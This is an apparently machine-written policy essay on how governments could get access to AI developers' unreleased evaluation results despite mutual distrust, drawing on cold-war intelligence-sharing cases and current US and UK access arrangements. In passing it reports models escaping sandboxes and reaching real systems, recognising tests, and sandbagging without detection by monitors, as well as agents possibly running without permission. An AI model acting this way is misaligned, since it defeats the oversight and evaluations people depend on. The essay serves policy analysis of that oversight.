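# Government access to AI developers' unreleased evaluation results when neither side trusts the other

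## What governments lack when evaluation results stay inside the company

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work, and publish only some of the results. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network therefore depends on a private company's files for much of its evidence.

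Governments have tried to obtain that evidence through access arrangements, meaning any contract, pledge, order or law under which a government receives a developer's results or tests its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models before release. These arrangements are hard to set up because each side has reason to expect the other to cheat. Officials suspect that companies will withhold damaging results, while companies suspect that officials will leak what they receive, use it for other purposes, or punish firms that report honestly.

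*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". It compared AI with older industries such as aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products so that they can judge the likely effect on markets.

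### What developers test

A developer has information to report before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company has by then, including the expected dates and computing power of the training run, the capability it expects, whether that capability comes near a risk threshold, and which teams will test the model and for how long. These are only forecasts and plans, but officials can check them against one another. More computing power and more data should yield a more capable model, so officials have reason to question a company that plans an enormous run but predicts a modest model.

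Testing proper begins during training, when developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, at various points. Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe its tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company generally evaluates several snapshots and judges risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless it notes otherwise, though, the figures it publishes come from the final snapshots. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question reveals little about whether it could have answered.

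In more than 200 pages, Anthropic covers tests of weapons-related biology and chemistry, the automation of AI research, hacking, harmful requests, dishonesty, and skill at ordinary work such as coding and law. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes an additional checkpoint, an alignment evaluation that tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This evaluation can block internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems before, or without, public release. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

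### What one evaluation produces

An evaluation result depends on the tasks, the model version, and the prompts and tools, as Anthropic's biology testing shows. One virology test consists of two long exercises, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model must design the acquisition of a dangerous virus from beginning to end. For several scores in the group of tests that includes this one, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering performance. The people who probed the model's biology skills by hand generally gave it web search and research tools.

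Each run leaves a transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. Graders turn the transcripts into scores, here 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats performance above 0.80 as notable. It then weighed these scores with its other biology tests and concluded, in a written judgement, that the model may have passed the point where it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

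A score is hard to interpret without a record of how it was produced. Anthropic recently updated another virology test, a set of questions with images, to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic regards the differences as meaningless for its risk assessment, and it may well be right, but an official who saw only one set of scores could not tell that the ranking depended on the setup. Human ratings vary more. When chemistry experts tried Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, the grade for a model that adds nothing to textbooks and a simple web search.

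Transcripts can also cast doubt on a good test result. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

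### The report, the results, the model and the records

A government might see four different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The public report is the easiest to obtain, but it is a summary written by the company, with parts removed. Anthropic, for example, has redacted many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. These summaries can also contain errors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using additional non-public material and found that the company had counted a missing reply to a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

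The unreleased evaluation results behind the report are the scores, transcripts, methods and conclusions that a developer holds but has not published, including those on models it has not released. Seeing them can change an assessment. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

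There is a great deal of this material, and the company itself may not know what is in it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

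Model access lets outsiders test a model themselves, which is different from seeing the developer's own results. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

Records of internal deployment show what happens when a company uses its own model, and they matter most for models that are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appeared to be more powerful than the best Claude model then on sale. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, so a model like this does not get one. The public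 learned of Model 2 from the redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

Some facts exist only in a company's internal records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. An outsider could have tested the model every day during that period without learning this, because the fault lay in how the company had set up its own systems.

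For the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning, and described how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust. METR could learn what the agents were able to do by testing the models, but whether the agents would be caught depended on the monitoring, which only the companies could describe.

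### Why testing the model is not enough

A developer's own results are useful even to an official who has access to the model, partly because testing takes time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before release and used them for three tests of its own. It based its assessment mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member, all provided by Anthropic. Repeating even a fraction of those benchmarks would have taken far longer, and the computing power for every rerun costs money.

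An outside tester also tends to receive only one version of a model at one point in time, so it cannot see the trend across snapshots that the developer uses to judge the model. That version may not be the most important one to test. The blogger thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and that Anthropic had another model in internal use.

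Governments may also lack skill at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help from its models as difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of them. Better prompts and tooling fix some of the failures. A low score in an outside test may therefore reflect the testers' lack of skill. It may also reflect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Developers have information that bears on these doubts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising METR's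 confidence that its own measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

Some evaluations can only be run inside the company. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model the company's own code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past moment, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. The test bears directly on whether AI is close to automating AI research, but nobody without those archives can run it.

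Outside testing is still useful when a government can see a company's internal results. An external partner, for example, caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Each kind of access reveals things the other does not, and a government with only one will not know what it is missing.

### Two ways to cheat

Bad results cost developers money. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and Axios reported that the company was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The people who design the tests, run them and decide which ones count mostly work for the firm that bears this cost.

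Officials have other reasons for doubt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The complaint is about how the company framed the incidents and does not show that it hid a result. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned, saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

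Developer defection means withholding, distorting or delaying results that the developer owes, or leaving the arrangement to avoid handing them over. For example, a developer might run 100 evaluations on an unreleased model and report the 95 that came out well but not the five that came out badly.

Every figure in that file is true, and officials could rerun any of the 95 tests and get the same result. But the company left out five bad results, so the reported failure rate is zero when the real rate is 5%. Officials can't tell from the file, because they never knew how many evaluations there were. The company may not think it is lying, since a manager under pressure to launch can usually find a flaw in each of the five tests, and developers often drop tests for legitimate reasons. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire a DNA-design evaluation that it no longer considers a meaningful proxy,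 and it skipped its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had become too capable for them.

Government defection means leaking shared results, using them for purposes outside the agreement, or punishing a developer for candour. In the same example, suppose the company reports all 100 results. The agency passes the five bad ones to a procurement office, which drops the company from a contract. A rival that reported only its good results wins the contract instead, so the next year the first company withholds its five bad results and reports the other 95.

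Companies have reason to fear this. *State of AI* (Benaich, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, which held a $200 million defence contract, insisted on binding limits to the use of its models. On February 27, 2026, the White House directed all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and by March 4 three departments had switched to OpenAI. The dispute was about terms of use and involved no shared evaluation results, so it does not count as government defection in the sense used here. Still, a company deciding whether to hand over five bad results will notice that the state receiving them is also a large customer that has shown it can leave quickly.

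### What durable access means

Access is durable if it survives a bad evaluation result, a change of government and a commercial race between developers. Most existing access has been through only some of these.

METR's pilot study let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot for robust accountability. As with the missing five evaluations, readers can see four participants but cannot tell whether there was a fifth. Anthropic likewise had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's account of the dangers from misbehaving models. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers' overall conclusion was close to its own, so this is weak evidence of what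 it would do after a damning verdict.

A new government can bring new priorities, and voluntary agreements are easy to change. CAISI, for example, renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the current administration's directives. A developer that agreed to share results with certain officials for certain purposes may later be dealing with different officials and purposes, while the government keeps the results it already has.

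When companies are racing, each extra week of outside testing is another week in which a competitor may release first. An analyst quoted by Axios argued that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would most likely be first to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area. A developer that believes something similar about its rivals has a strong reason to send the government its five bad results after launch rather than before. Under a durable arrangement, the government would already have those results by launch.

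## Can control replace trust? The theory and its cold-war evidence

Allied intelligence services have much the same problem with one another as governments have with AI developers. Each service wants what the other has found but cannot look through its files, and each suspects that the other will withhold something or let a secret leak. Some have shared intelligence for decades anyway. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh proposed an explanation in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007). He argued that partners who distrust each other can cooperate by writing control into their agreement. Walsh wrote about states, not companies, so applying his argument to AI developers is an analogy. Scholars also disagree about whether the argument holds for states.

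### How secrecy protects a cheat

In Walsh's account, the side that supplies intelligence can cheat by inventing it, withholding it, or exaggerating how good its sources are. The side that receives it can pass it to a third party, either on purpose or because a spy works in one of its offices. Officials and developers fear similar things from each other. But developers also fear that the government will punish them for honesty, a risk Walsh doesn't list.

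Governments that sign treaties usually try to make cheating visible. They set up monitoring bodies, respond to violations in kind, and link agreements so that a state that cheats on one loses the benefits of the others. Institutionalist scholars argue that these methods can sustain cooperation because states value their reputation for honesty.

Secrecy undermines these methods. A government that accuses its partner of withholding intelligence has to reveal what the intelligence was about, so it may prefer to keep quiet. The partner then keeps its reputation and can cheat again. Cheating is also hard to detect, because intelligence services hide their sources even from other agencies of their own government. They usually share a conclusion drawn from many pieces of evidence, and an analyst can distort that conclusion more easily than the evidence itself.

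Walsh's alternative comes from relational contracting, a branch of economics about why some exchanges take place between independent buyers and sellers and others inside a firm. Suppose a carmaker depends on a single supplier for a part that fits only its own cars. The supplier can raise the part's price or lower its quality, and no contract will cover every way of doing so. The carmaker might do better to buy the supplier and manage it directly.

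Walsh argued that states do something similar, though they stop short of a takeover. In what he calls a hierarchy, one state makes the main decisions and the other agrees to follow them. The dominant state gains the right to interpret the agreement in unforeseen situations, inspect the other's work, and punish breaches without retaliation. Hierarchical control therefore goes further than monitoring, which only means observing whether a partner keeps the terms.

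### When control is worth its price

Control costs money and reduces goodwill, so Walsh expects states to use it only sometimes. Their choice depends on what each side gains from sharing, how much it would lose if the other defected, and what it would cost to create and run the hierarchy.

These imply a sequence of decisions. The receiving state first asks whether the other has accurate intelligence worth more than what it must give in return, such as money or diplomatic support. If not, the states share little or nothing. If so, both estimate how likely the other is to defect and how much harm would follow. If the expected harm is much smaller than the benefit, they sign an ordinary agreement that leaves each free to run its own affairs. If the expected harm is greater, they consider hierarchy, and they adopt it if access to the intelligence is worth the burden of control. Otherwise they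 do not share.

The more a state gains from sharing intelligence with a partner, the more damage that partner can usually do. Walsh imagines two states that watch the same country, one by photographing its military sites and the other by running informants in its government. By dividing the work, each gets a fuller picture for less money. But if the state with the cameras points them elsewhere, its partner may learn almost nothing about the country's missile production. Walsh therefore expects control to appear in relationships with the most valuable partners.

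He doesn't quantify any of this, which makes the theory hard to refute. If a critic finds a case where a partner was valuable and untrustworthy but no hierarchy formed, a defender can reply that control would have been too burdensome.

### Five devices, and why both sides accept them

Walsh lists five ways an agreement can protect against defection. The partners can limit sharing to topics on which their interests coincide, so that neither gains much by cheating. They can also specify exactly what each owes, so that both know what counts as a breach. Neither method involves hierarchy, since each party still makes its own decisions.

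The other three do involve it. The dominant state can monitor its partner directly by demanding some of the raw material behind a conclusion, vetting sources and employees, or supervising part of the work. It can threaten punishment, usually the withdrawal of something the partner relies on, such as shared intelligence, money, or a private channel to senior officials. And it can restructure the partner's organisation through training, equipment and funds for reform, so that the people who handle the intelligence want the arrangement to work.

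In practice these devices overlap. In *Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency*, a later article about South Vietnam, Walsh (2008) explained that a state can gain several kinds of control just by paying its partner's bills. It can demand accounts, learn from them what the partner is really doing, and threaten to stop paying. Advisers on loan work in a similar way. They bring expertise but stay loyal to the state that sent them.

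A weaker state gives up some independence under such terms. It may accept them because the stronger state will not share otherwise, or in return for aid or military protection. Submitting to inspection also makes the weaker state's promises more believable, so it keeps receiving those benefits.

The stronger state has to reassure its partner as well as pay it, because the powers that let it catch a cheating partner also let it exploit an honest one. Walsh argues that it can offer this reassurance by deliberately making itself vulnerable. If it lets the partner specialise in work that it does not duplicate, or builds a listening post jointly with the partner, the partner can do real damage by leaving. The stronger state should want less control over a partner that seems reliable, because control is expensive.

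### The Gehlen Organization

Reinhard Gehlen ran the German army's intelligence on the Soviet Union from 1942 until Hitler dismissed him in April 1945. *American Intelligence and the Gehlen Organization, 1945-49* (Ruffner, 1997) describes how Gehlen hid his files in Bavaria and waited there to surrender to the Americans. By October 1946 the US Army was paying for a revived service under Gehlen and his colleague Hermann Baun, who claimed to have about 600 agents in the Soviet zone of Germany.

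The Army had little control over what it was paying for. Its few officers on the site barely knew who the agents were, so they could not easily check the reports. When the Army tried to hand the operation to civilian intelligence, Crosby Lewis, a senior American intelligence officer in Germany, insisted on seeing all the records and the names of the leading figures and agents. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's immediate predecessor, also thought the reports unreliable unless Americans knew the people and operations behind them. It objected to the price as well, which was $2.5 million a year, compared with $120,000 for its own German mission.

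Samuel Bossard, who evaluated the operation for the Group in 1947, disagreed. After two months he concluded that getting information quickly and in quantity mattered more than control. He found no sign that the Germans had abused American confidence, and he recommended taking the operation over.

The CIA did so in July 1949, shortly after the founding of West Germany. *Forging an Intelligence Partnership*, a documentary history the CIA compiled for its German counterpart, sets out the terms of a Basic Agreement by James Critchfield, the head of the CIA base. Gehlen had to supply his financial records and complete details of his operations, and he needed American approval to deal with foreign services. The Americans would review all projects and budgets. But Gehlen kept sole authority inside his organisation. Critchfield passed instructions to him, and the Americans on the site had only an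 advisory and liaison role. Nearly 50 of them worked at the base in Pullach, near Munich, by October 1949. The CIA paid the organisation $125,000 a month.

According to Walsh, the CIA attached staff to every department of Gehlen's organisation, received all its reports and evaluations, and decided what intelligence it should look for. The CIA barred Gehlen from collecting intelligence in western Germany, closely managed his operations in the east, and approved those in other areas of Soviet influence case by case. US Army counterintelligence also secretly watched the organisation.

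The demand for the names of Gehlen's staff caused the most friction. The Americans worried that he might hire people with close ties to the Nazi regime, who would be vulnerable to blackmail. But by the early 1950s they had stopped insisting on thorough checks, and dozens of his staff had served in the Gestapo or the SD, the intelligence service of the SS.

Gehlen resisted other terms almost from the start. In October 1949 he told Critchfield that he would not supply full operational details, and that he wanted his own contacts with foreign services and with the new government in Bonn. The CIA says this remained a source of strain for seven years, and admits that its control was "incomplete".

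Control also failed to keep out spies. The National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, posted an earlier volume of the CIA's history, which concedes that Gehlen's group "suffered devastating penetrations by the KGB". According to a 2005 newsletter for staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which appears in The Intercept's *Did You Know that the CIA Established the German Intelligence Service?* (2018), it had become "increasingly difficult to tell who was using whom".

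For seven years, the CIA received intelligence it valued from people it did not trust. It did not get everything the agreement entitled it to, and it could not stop Soviet agents from getting some of the intelligence too.

### The UKUSA agreement

Britain and the United States trusted each other more. In March 1946 they signed an agreement, later known as UKUSA, to share signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications. They later extended it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), an NSA press release, calls it the continuing foundation of the two countries' cooperation in signals intelligence.

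Walsh wrote three years before the two governments released the papers, so he had to infer the terms from an earlier wartime agreement. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reported that the released text requires each party to hand over its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". Under such a duty, a party that withholds something breaks the agreement even if nobody knew to ask for it. Both governments also agreed not to spy on each other and not to tell any third party about the pact.

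Walsh picked this partnership as a hard case for his theory because historians usually describe it as among the most equal in modern history. He still found elements of hierarchy. The United States paid most of the shared costs, which gave it leverage, and it stationed staff in Britain and British territories, where they had direct access to most of the raw intercepts. The two governments also adopted common security procedures and limited how widely each could circulate the other's material among its own officials.

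Some of this fits his definition poorly, because the limits on circulation applied to Washington as well as London and so put neither in charge.

This partnership also survived the discovery of Soviet agents inside the British government. The Americans kept sharing intelligence, partly because they believed that the Soviet Union had penetrated the US government about as badly. British intelligence also overlapped with theirs, so a leak in London harmed them less than one in Germany, where they had few sources of their own.

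### What the comparison can support

The two cases involve the same dominant state, the same adversary and the same period. The United States feared German defection more than British defection and, as Walsh's theory predicts, demanded much more control over the Germans.

An obvious rival explanation is that the United States had just defeated and occupied Germany, and could insist on more or less what it liked. Walsh accepted that the occupation made control easier, but he pointed out that the Americans could have used their position to do all the spying themselves. Instead, they chose to pay for a German service and build listening posts with it. His point helps explain why the United States wanted a partner more than why the Germans accepted. Walsh also drew mainly on American documents, which are a better guide to American motives than to German ones.

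South Vietnam offers a better test, because the balance of power stayed much the same while American needs changed. Until 1967 the United States relied on bombing and its own troops, and had little need for South Vietnamese intelligence. When officials proposed a combined command in 1965, the American commander, General William Westmoreland, opposed it partly because he feared leaks. When the strategy shifted to finding insurgents who lived among civilians, the Americans needed local police and informants.

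The Americans pressed for police reforms and sent more advisers, who reported up the American chain of command. They also created their own village-by-village measure of security, so that South Vietnamese officials could not tamper with the figures. South Vietnam was as unreliable a partner as before, but its intelligence had become more valuable, so the United States now considered control worth the effort.

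Whether control improved the intelligence is less clear. Walsh thinks it did, noting that between 1968 and 1970 the share of rural people in relatively secure villages rose by 20 percent. But that share is an indirect measure of intelligence sharing, and much else in the war affected it. In 1970 the CIA estimated that at least 30,000 enemy agents still worked inside the South Vietnamese government. Walsh also warns that a partner under close control may never learn to manage on its own and may come to prefer dependence.

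A few chosen cases cannot show how often control works, partly because they leave out any government that refused inspection and so never became a partner. Nobody knows how much Gehlen would have withheld under a looser agreement, because the CIA never tried one.

### Counter-evidence and the case for trust

Walsh later tested four hypotheses on a wider range of countries in a book. J.B. Webb's review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, titled *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (Webb 2010), reported mixed support for the hypotheses. The British partnership, in which Walsh had earlier found elements of hierarchy, now served as the best example of states that need little formal structure. The United States did not form a working relationship with France because it saw little to gain and doubted France's reliability. It shared only some interests with Colombia and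 spent less, and intelligence sharing stayed limited.

Webb accepted that money and training can persuade states to share information against their other interests. His main doubt was whether the United States is always the dominant party. When it badly needs information that only a few partners can supply, it may not be dominant, however rich it is.

Ryan Bock's doctoral dissertation, *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* (2012), looked for hierarchy in two relationships that Walsh had not chosen, Britain's wartime intelligence sharing with the Soviet Union and with the United States. Bock judged that both met Walsh's conditions, including a clear difference in power, so hierarchy should have appeared, but he concluded that neither case supported the hypothesis well. The table compares his findings with the two arrangements that Walsh described.

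| Device | CIA and Gehlen, 1949–56 | UKUSA, from 1946 | Britain and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Britain and the United States, 1940–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the topics | Yes, mainly the Soviet bloc | Yes, signals intelligence | Yes, mainly German forces | Yes, the Axis powers |
| Specify what is shared | Yes, including operations and accounts | Yes, routine sharing of nearly everything | No formal agreement | Yes, with a written division of work |
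| Monitor directly | Yes, staff in every department | In part, through American staff at British sites | No | Unclear; each side kept some watch |
| Attach punishments | Yes, the CIA could cut funding | Only indirectly, since the US paid most of the costs | No, London refused | None in writing, and rare in practice |
| Restructure the partner | In part, through pressure for reform | In part, through common training and procedures | No, London rejected proposals | No; a British officer proposed reforms to an American agency |

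The Soviet case is stronger evidence against Walsh's theory than the American case, in which the partners had little fear of each other and Walsh would expect them to do without control. British officers in Moscow grew so frustrated that they asked to withhold information until the Soviets shared more. London refused because the Red Army was holding off Hitler, and it would not put that at risk for anything the officers might extract. Bock treats Britain as the stronger party because the Soviet Union depended on its supplies early in the war. Britain arguably needed the Red Army at least as much, which strengthens Webb's point that it is hard to tell who is dominant.

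Bock also noticed that West Germany and South Vietnam were already subordinate to the United States before they began sharing intelligence. A state may be able to extend control over a dependent partner but not easily establish it over an independent one. Bock himself thinks democracies find it easier to work together. He admits that a common language may have helped Britain and the United States, and that two wartime cases are too few for a general conclusion.

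Other scholars think cooperation depends mostly on trust. Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens (2022), in *The Social Ties that Bind*, argue that control is too expensive, and reaches too little of what a partner does, to explain lasting cooperation. Monitoring a partner takes money and staff, and it can increase distrust. A partner that accepts funding may also keep its independence. The Dutch domestic security service accepted considerable funding from the CIA early in the Cold War but still turned down some of the CIA's requests.

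Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to a partner because one expects it to behave well. Officials base that expectation on the partner's competence, integrity and goodwill, which they learn about from working together and from other services' gossip. These relationships can survive a betrayal. In 2013 it emerged that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken into the network of the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom. A Belgian oversight committee concluded that trust had been damaged, but one of the Belgian services argued for continuing to cooperate.

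Trust can also fail, and Tuinier and colleagues describe a serious case. Between 2000 and 2002, fabricated intelligence about Iraqi biological weapons reached American decision-makers through the German services, even though the Americans were right to regard the Germans as a reliable partner. Demanding to see the raw material, one of Walsh's forms of monitoring, is therefore a sensible precaution even between partners who trust each other.

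Control is hard to separate from trust in practice. A CIA officer who spent every day in Gehlen's headquarters inspected his hosts and also got to know them. A resident evaluator, meaning an outside official or auditor who works inside a developer, would do both too. The evidence fits a modest version of Walsh's claim, in which control can help people start sharing before they trust each other and can uncover some of what they would otherwise hide.

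### A company is not a junior ally

Part of the theory applies easily to AI. Like an intelligence service, a developer shares conclusions, such as Anthropic's judgement of its biology tests, that rest on evidence outsiders cannot see. An official who receives only the conclusion cannot tell whether another reader of the same tests would have agreed. A developer can also unintentionally fail to report something, as when Anthropic's scan of its transcripts missed a fourth intrusion.

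But AI companies work under less secrecy than spies do. Once a company releases a model, customers and independent researchers can test it and may expose false claims about it, which could damage the company's reputation. This gives developers some reason to be honest about the models they release. That reason is much weaker for models deployed only internally, which outsiders cannot test unless the company lets them.

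A state's power to legislate gives it a great advantage over a company. The CIA had to negotiate with Gehlen, and it accepted from the start that the terms would change as West Germany regained its sovereignty. A legislature can require a domestic company to report results and admit inspectors whether or not the company agrees. In that respect a developer resembles the already subordinate partners that Bock noticed. But unlike Walsh's subordinate state, a developer keeps the right to contest a penalty, which it can do in court.

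A frontier developer is much stronger than Gehlen was in both money and knowledge. The CIA funded his organisation, and when a currency reform cut the value of the monthly payment by as much as three-quarters, the agency refused to pay more and the organisation had to shed staff. Developers raise their own money, and Anthropic kept training more capable models after the White House turned federal agencies away from its products. Developers also employ many of the people who best understand how to test these systems, and only a few companies have such systems. They are the scarce suppliers that Webb had in mind, and a government that depends on them may not be the dominant party.

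Governments may also hesitate to use the power they have. Britain needed the Red Army, so it did not press the Soviet Union. A government that relies on a company's models for defence, or wants its own AI industry to stay ahead of a rival country's, has a similar reason to overlook a late or incomplete report.

Reassurance is harder to transfer. Walsh's dominant state shows good faith by investing in something its partner could ruin. A government could develop tests jointly with a company and come to depend on its help, but it could still change the law or cancel a contract. Walsh also treats each state more or less as a single actor, whereas a developer worries about the testing agency's file reaching the procurement office. UKUSA's limits on circulating material within each government address that worry more directly than anything in Gehlen's agreement.

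A company can also lobby legislators to narrow a reporting duty or to cut the budget of the agency that inspects it. Gehlen did something comparable on a small scale. While the CIA was paying for his organisation, he courted the new government in Bonn in the hope that it would take the organisation over, which it did in 1956.

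## Choosing the legal basis for access

A government that wants a developer's unreleased evaluation results can ask for them, require them as a condition of buying the company's products, issue an executive order, pass a statute, or serve a subpoena, which is a legal demand for particular documents or testimony. The choice determines what officials can demand, who can end the arrangement, and what happens to a party that breaks it.

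The legal basis for access determines whether officials see the developer's own results or only get to test its model. Announcements often call both "access", but the difference is large. If a developer ran 100 evaluations and disliked five of the results, officials who only test the model may never repeat those five evaluations.

### Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements, promising the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, and on May 5, 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

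The 2026 terms allow more officials to take part in testing. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* describes CAISI's original mandate as leading unclassified evaluations. The newer agreements also support testing in classified settings, and NIST says evaluators from across government may take part. Their involvement should improve the tests, especially of weapons-related skills, because much of the relevant expertise is in other agencies. It also means more people could leak what they learn or use it in a contracting decision.

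NIST's announcement describes government-run evaluations, joint research and "information-sharing", but it mentions no duty for developers to hand over their own results. A company may well share some of them, but it could withhold its five bad results without breaking any of the terms NIST describes.

CAISI also has no statutory basis. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that the center still lacked permanent legal standing, and that lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it but passed none. In March, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) had urged Congress to authorise the center and protect its mission from political turnover. The institute is a think tank sympathetic to the administration.

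Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the center's leaders to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an earlier report of a plan to move three of them to the White House. A developer that agreed to work with technical staff in the Commerce Department could therefore end up dealing with the president's advisers without anyone breaking the agreement.

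Informality has had one advantage, which is that testing could continue with one part of the government while another treated the company as a threat. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to loosen limits on autonomous weapons.

UK AISI also works by agreement. The British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, and the institute signed one on safety research with Google DeepMind that December. Both include some exchange of technical information as well as work on models, so they come a little closer to covering the developer's own findings than NIST's description does. But these memoranda only record what the parties intend to do. If OpenAI sent less than UK AISI had hoped for, the institute could complain or publish less favourable comments about the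 company, but it could not sue.

### Conditions attached to a purchase

A purchasing contract can give the government more leverage, because the government is paying. An agency can list the documents it wants, withhold payment until they arrive, and end the contract if they do not. A supplier that knowingly lies to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government.

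In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal purchasing policy, told agencies buying large language models to obtain documents such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and its model or system cards. The aim was to check for political bias, and most of these documents are already public. An agency could also obtain unreleased test results by requiring them in the contract.

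However, the contract would normally cover only the product the agency buys, not an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2. This route is also weakest when relations are bad. Anthropic's defence contract did not stop it from refusing terms it disliked, and once a government stops buying from a company, it has no new contracts through which to require documents. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because the official who reads the bad results may also decide whether to renew the contract.

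### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Trump administration, which had mostly left AI companies alone, began to consider reviewing models before release. This led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2.

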